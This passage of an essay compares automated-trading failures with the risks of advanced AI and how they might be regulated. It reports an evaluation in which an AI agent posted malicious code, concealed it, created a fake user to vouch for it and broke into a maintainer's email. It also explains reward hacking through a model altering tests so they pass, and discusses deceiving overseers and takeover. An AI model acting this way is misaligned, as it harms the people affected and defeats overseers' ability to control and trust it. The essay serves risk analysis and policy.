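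Regulators have done much less to make new rules. In 2023, under Gensler, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest from the technology they used with customers, such as an app that steered people towards trades that benefited the broker. The proposal would not have dealt with any of the three harms, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The CFTC's staff reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules applied to their use of AI. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published reports on AI in 2021 and 2025. Aldridge and Krawciw credit both reports with identifying gaps in firms' governance, but say neither proposed controls that a firm could put directly into practice.

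Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. The warning is consistent with the Bank's calmer finding in April, which was about how firms were using AI at the time. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions among AI agents at brokers. Like Senator Kaufman's questions in 2009, they identify a danger without estimating its size.

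Older rules would limit some of the damage, because the market access rule and the price bands apply whichever program sends the order. But the market access rule mainly covers mistakes and firms that exceed their limits. A customer's agent that sells shares the customer owns breaks no limit, even if 400 others sell the same share at the same moment. Neither rule would detect programs that trade too little to keep their profits up.

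Regulators could reach the fourth level of foresight, an estimate of size, for the shared-model danger. Brokers that offer accounts for AI agents know what those accounts hold, and can often find out which models the agents use. A regulator could ask the largest brokers for these figures, add up the holdings in each share by model, and compare each total with the bids that usually wait in the order book. Regulators never made such an estimate for portfolio insurance before the 1987 crash. They could start with small companies' shares, where a few hundred agents could try to sell more than buyers would take.

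## What does this record say about forecasting the risks of advanced AI?

Writers on AI safety often cite the flash crash of 2010. It appears in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, although the program that sold the futures followed one fixed rule and did not learn. Several writers misdescribe the crash in ways that change its lesson. AI researchers also disagree about whether the worst risks of advanced AI will resemble earlier failures.

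### What AI writers make of the flash crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the crash in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines far more intelligent than people. The blog review *Superintelligence* (2016) quotes his account at length. As Bostrom told it, fast traders passed contracts among themselves, the rising volume led the selling program to sell faster, and prices spiralled down. His main lesson was that capable people can give a program an instruction based on a normally sound assumption, and the program will keep following it after the assumption fails.

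The facts support him on this point. Heavy trading usually means that a large sell order is easy to fill, but on 6 May it did not, because the same contracts kept changing hands.

Bostrom's claim that high-frequency traders started withdrawing as prices fell is less well supported. Kirilenko and colleagues later found that the fastest firms in the E-mini kept to their usual trading pattern, although one cannot tell from records of completed trades whether those firms cancelled bids.

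Bostrom also pointed out that automation helped to end the crash, because the five-second pause in futures trading began automatically. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, gives a different ending, in which prices fell "before human intervention restored stability". People did help later, by buying shares again and cancelling thousands of trades. But the futures, where the fall began, started to recover after an automatic pause too short for most people to react to. A reader of the survey might conclude that a human supervisor is a sufficient safeguard against fast systems, when the crash suggests nearly the opposite.

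Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the 2010 flash crash to illustrate what can go wrong when many AI agents respond to each other. They argue that competition pushes firms to use agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so they expect more instability wherever fast agents spread. The comparison with 1962 supports them, since a similar fall and rebound took two trading days then and about half an hour in 2010.

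They are less convincing about trading volume, which was almost eight times as high during the crash as at the same time the day before. They attribute the increase to high-frequency algorithms, but high-frequency firms' share of E-mini trading fell from 34 to 29 per cent that day, so other traders' volume must have grown faster.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when a group of AI systems behaves abnormally, or make the systems return to an earlier strategy. In trading, the 2010 pause seems to have worked, but halts in individual funds made it harder for prices to recover in August 2015. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if somebody has tested that version recently. At Knight Capital, technicians removed new code from seven servers that were working properly, which started the faulty old program on all of them.

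Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, matches each of six dangers with a historical precedent. Chin compares an AI that suddenly seizes power to the 1973 military coup in Chile, and a gradual loss of human control to the flash crash. Chin reasons that firms adopted automated trading over years and the market then collapsed in minutes, so a disaster does not require a sudden leap in technology.

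That is right about the timing, but the crash does not fit the danger Chin describes. In Chin's model of gradual loss of control, AI takes over people's jobs until they can no longer support themselves and lose their autonomy. Chin concedes that nobody lost their autonomy or their life in the crash. The disappearance of the New York specialists is a closer match, because no regulator could realistically have reversed it. But people still controlled the rules, and exchanges were able to impose halts on the new firms a month after the crash.

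### Known dangers on a larger scale

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. They think AI will transform the economy over decades and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations.

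Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to make resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the main approach to catastrophic risks. According to a short summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, they list several ways to control AI that do not depend on giving it the right goals, including audits, monitoring and circuit breakers. Most of these have counterparts in the rules for share trading. They also argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

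Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They regard alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected.

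The later essay also treats sudden acceleration more seriously. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios of very fast progress and saw no need to look beyond the world they described. In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues planned regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, to get early warning of an acceleration. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work.

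### Systems with goals of their own

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that humans make today, and anybody who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the American military.

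The argument starts from training, where developers reward a model for high scores. A model can earn these without sharing its developers' goals, and as models become more capable, they find more unintended ways to raise the score. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's main example, a safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the AI agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When people obstructed it, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code, and broke into the email of the software's maintainer.

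Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers did not slow down. He doubted that developers' risk assessment and governance were mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong.

Ruder gave no probability for his collapse scenario in 1987, and the SEC gave none for vanishing liquidity in 2010. Christiano's figures make his warning easier to check, although a single year will not settle much, because an outcome with a probability of one-third fails to happen two times out of three. If somebody thinks Christiano's one-third and a sceptic's 2 per cent are equally likely to be right, and a year then passes without superintelligence even though developers have not slowed down, that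 person should still give Christiano's figure about a 40 per cent chance of being right.

### What each side can take from the markets

Most of the market harms fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, because they had precedents such as the forced selling of 1929. Trading took nearly four decades to move from floors to screens, and after the flash crash regulators and exchanges added trading halts and price bands without dismantling the existing system.

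Known risks can also spread to new markets. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that flash crashes are familiar, but that AI agents could bring similarly fast feedback loops to markets such as insurance and household energy. Suppose 10,000 households let AI agents choose their electricity supplier. Supplier A charges £100 a month and supplier B charges £101, so all the agents pick A. Supplier A cannot buy enough cheap power for everybody and raises its price to £110. All the agents move to B, which raises its price to £112, and they all move back. Prices rise although nobody is using more electricity. When people chose for themselves, only a few switched in any month, which acted as a safeguard. This market also has no central exchange that could halt trading.

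The record gives less support to the idea that institutions will cope. Regulators mostly wrote their rules after failures that made the news, so resilience here meant repairing the system after damage it could survive.

Christiano's side can cite the feedback through trading volume, which nobody in authority had described before it happened. Min and Borch call crashes caused by interactions between algorithms "a new type of systemic risk". In simulations, learning programs have also kept prices uncompetitive and punished each other for deviating, without being told to do either.

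But none of the trading programs behind the real failures had goals of its own. Knight's router ran for 45 minutes because staff could not work out which system was responsible, and it did nothing to hide or to stay connected. The 2016 reviewer of Bostrom's book suggested that people picture the flash crash instead of *The Terminator* when thinking about dangerous AI, because the programs did their damage without intent. The flash crash is a good image for accidents, but it leaves out the danger that worries Christiano most.

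The closest market parallel to that danger is people who put their own interests first. Nasdaq's dealers did so for years in a way regulators had not anticipated, and a rogue trader ran up large losses at MF Global. Employers have always had to watch for employees who secretly pursue their own ends.

An AI agent that deceives its overseers would therefore be a known danger by the definition used for market harms, but an important safeguard would be missing. A firm can dismiss a rogue trader and the police can arrest one, but Christiano claims that nothing comparable would work against systems much more capable than people. Chin's example of the Chilean coup raises the same issue, because the government depended on a group that it then could not stop. Whether the danger is called old or new matters less than whether the safeguards that dealt with earlier cases would still work.

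### Where the comparison breaks down

Exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the flash crash, which they could do because they had a record of every trade and authority over the brokers on both sides. A developer has no such power over a copied AI model, because anyone who obtains the file of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it elsewhere. Christiano thinks theft could undo a developer's decision to hold back a dangerous model for safety reasons.

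Some automated actions are also irreversible. Hammond and colleagues describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

Market losses also had limits. A share price cannot fall below zero, and Knight's shareholders could lose no more than they had invested. Most of the roughly $1 trillion in market value lost on 6 May 2010 was recovered within the hour. A crash can do lasting damage to an economy, as in the years after 1929, but central banks can lend money to contain it, as the Federal Reserve promised to do in October 1987. By contrast, Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, and he does not expect the survivors to be able to undo it by voting.

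Regulators learned about markets mainly by watching them fail. If AI causes many moderate accidents before it can cause a catastrophe, governments can write rules after each one, slowly and imperfectly, as the SEC did. If the first serious failure is one that people cannot recover from, governments will have no chance to write rules afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption makes the first case likely, while Christiano thinks AI could pass from manageable to uncontrollable within months. The market record cannot show which view is right, because no market technology ever improved itself.

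Market regulators also had earlier episodes to study, such as Blue Monday in 1962 and the quantitative funds' losses in 2007. The evidence for AI systems that work against the people in charge comes mostly from tests. Hammond and colleagues found a case study for every type of risk in their report except the emergence of new goals or abilities in a group of AI systems. They knew of no example of this happening with advanced AI in an obviously dangerous way, and called their discussion of this risk "necessarily quite speculative". Tests are better than nothing, and the market record suggests people should take small warnings seriously. Knight made a $7.5 million mistake less than ten months before its $460 million one.

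The last difference is access. Brokers had to register, their orders carried an identifier, and the SEC could inspect their records, even if its inspectors spent only a few days at each exchange. A regulator could also read the rule in the 2010 selling program and work out what it would do. Reading the weights of a modern AI model does not reveal how it will behave, so evaluators have to test it. Hammond and colleagues recommend testing a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave while it seems to be unwatched. The Nasdaq dealers show why this is necessary, since a visiting inspector would have found them quoting legal prices.

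The comparison between electronic trading and AI holds up well in one respect. Developers mostly test their AI systems in isolation, according to Hammond and colleagues, although the systems will soon interact with each other. On 6 May 2010, each trading firm's data checks were sensible on their own, and the danger came from many firms pausing trading at the same time.

### A warning that came true

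In 2016 Dario Amodei, Christiano and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five ways AI systems might cause accidents. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess learns to switch off its own cameras. Two years earlier, Bostrom had described the extreme case, in which a system trained to please its supervisors might, once it was powerful enough, seize control of the reward instead of pleasing them.

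Suppose an AI model is trained to repair faulty software and gets one point if an automatic test passes. An honest repair passes 70 per cent of the time, but the model can also alter the test so that it always passes. If a checker catches 20 per cent of the alterations and gives them no points, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and honest work earns 0.7, so training strengthens the cheating. The checker has to catch more than 30 per cent to reverse this. Even then, if it catches the clumsy alterations and misses the subtle ones, training will favour subtle cheating.

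Ten years later, Christiano could point to a real case. According to Field's report of the Toronto lectures, AI systems are learning to game their grading as they become more complex. The Claude agent that invented a user to vouch for its code is an example, because it pursued its assigned task in a way nobody intended.

This was a good forecast by the standards of the market record. The researchers described the mechanism when AI systems could do very little, and the harm later appeared in the form they described. The danger was already known, because people had gamed their targets long before computers did. But this is a single forecast, chosen because it came true.

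Tests for this behaviour are hard to interpret because a model that rarely cheats in them may be honest, or it may cheat in ways they don't detect. Even if the model is honest, that might not last. Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. Assuming that results from today's models will hold for much more capable ones would be similar to the mistake regulators made in 1987, when they judged portfolio insurance by how it had behaved at less than a quarter of its later size.

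### Reports, audits and pauses

Three American states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

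Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stronger measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

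| Purpose | In share trading | For advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the safeguards | Written controls and a yearly certificate, from 2011 | Published safety frameworks in California and New York |
| Check the description | Voluntary independent reviews of exchanges, from 1989 | Annual independent audits in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Report failures | Exchanges tell the SEC promptly | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
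| Block a dangerous action | Automatic checks on every order | Amodei's proposed power to stop training |
| Give people time to think | Halts of 15 minutes | Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days |

The state laws rely mostly on disclosure, which was the weakest part of the market rules. Knight wrote, revised and certified a description of its controls, and still had nothing that could stop its router. Independent audits should catch more than a firm's review of itself. But the GAO warned in 1991 that a regulator without experts cannot tell a good review from a bad one. That warning applies to Illinois too, and AI is much harder to assess than trading systems were.

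Incident reports can tell a regulator about near misses, which the Chicago Fed thought were going unrecorded in 2010. They will not stop an accident in progress, since Knight's failure lasted about 45 minutes and a reporting deadline may be 72 hours. For learning about near misses, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Knight lost less than half that sum. A developer need not report a model's cheating in ordinary use unless it meets a stricter test, such as the model deceiving the developer to get around its controls in a way that raises the catastrophic risk.

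Amodei's proposals resemble the market rules that worked better, because they would prevent actions rather than describe them. They would also come before a disaster, unlike almost every market rule in this record.

Anthropic might well gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, but that does not show that the rules are bad. Brokers that already checked their customers' orders gained from the market access rule, and other investors then paid less to trade.

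A compulsory wait would raise the problems that exchanges had with trading halts. Somebody would have to define a "much stronger" model, and a developer could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count, or rush its research before reaching the threshold. The length of the wait also has to suit what people will do with the time. Five seconds was enough for computers to send new orders in 2010, but SEC staff judged that the first half-hour halt of October 1997 had done little good. Sixty days would be useful if evaluators had access to the model from the first day and the authority to extend the wait if they found a problem.
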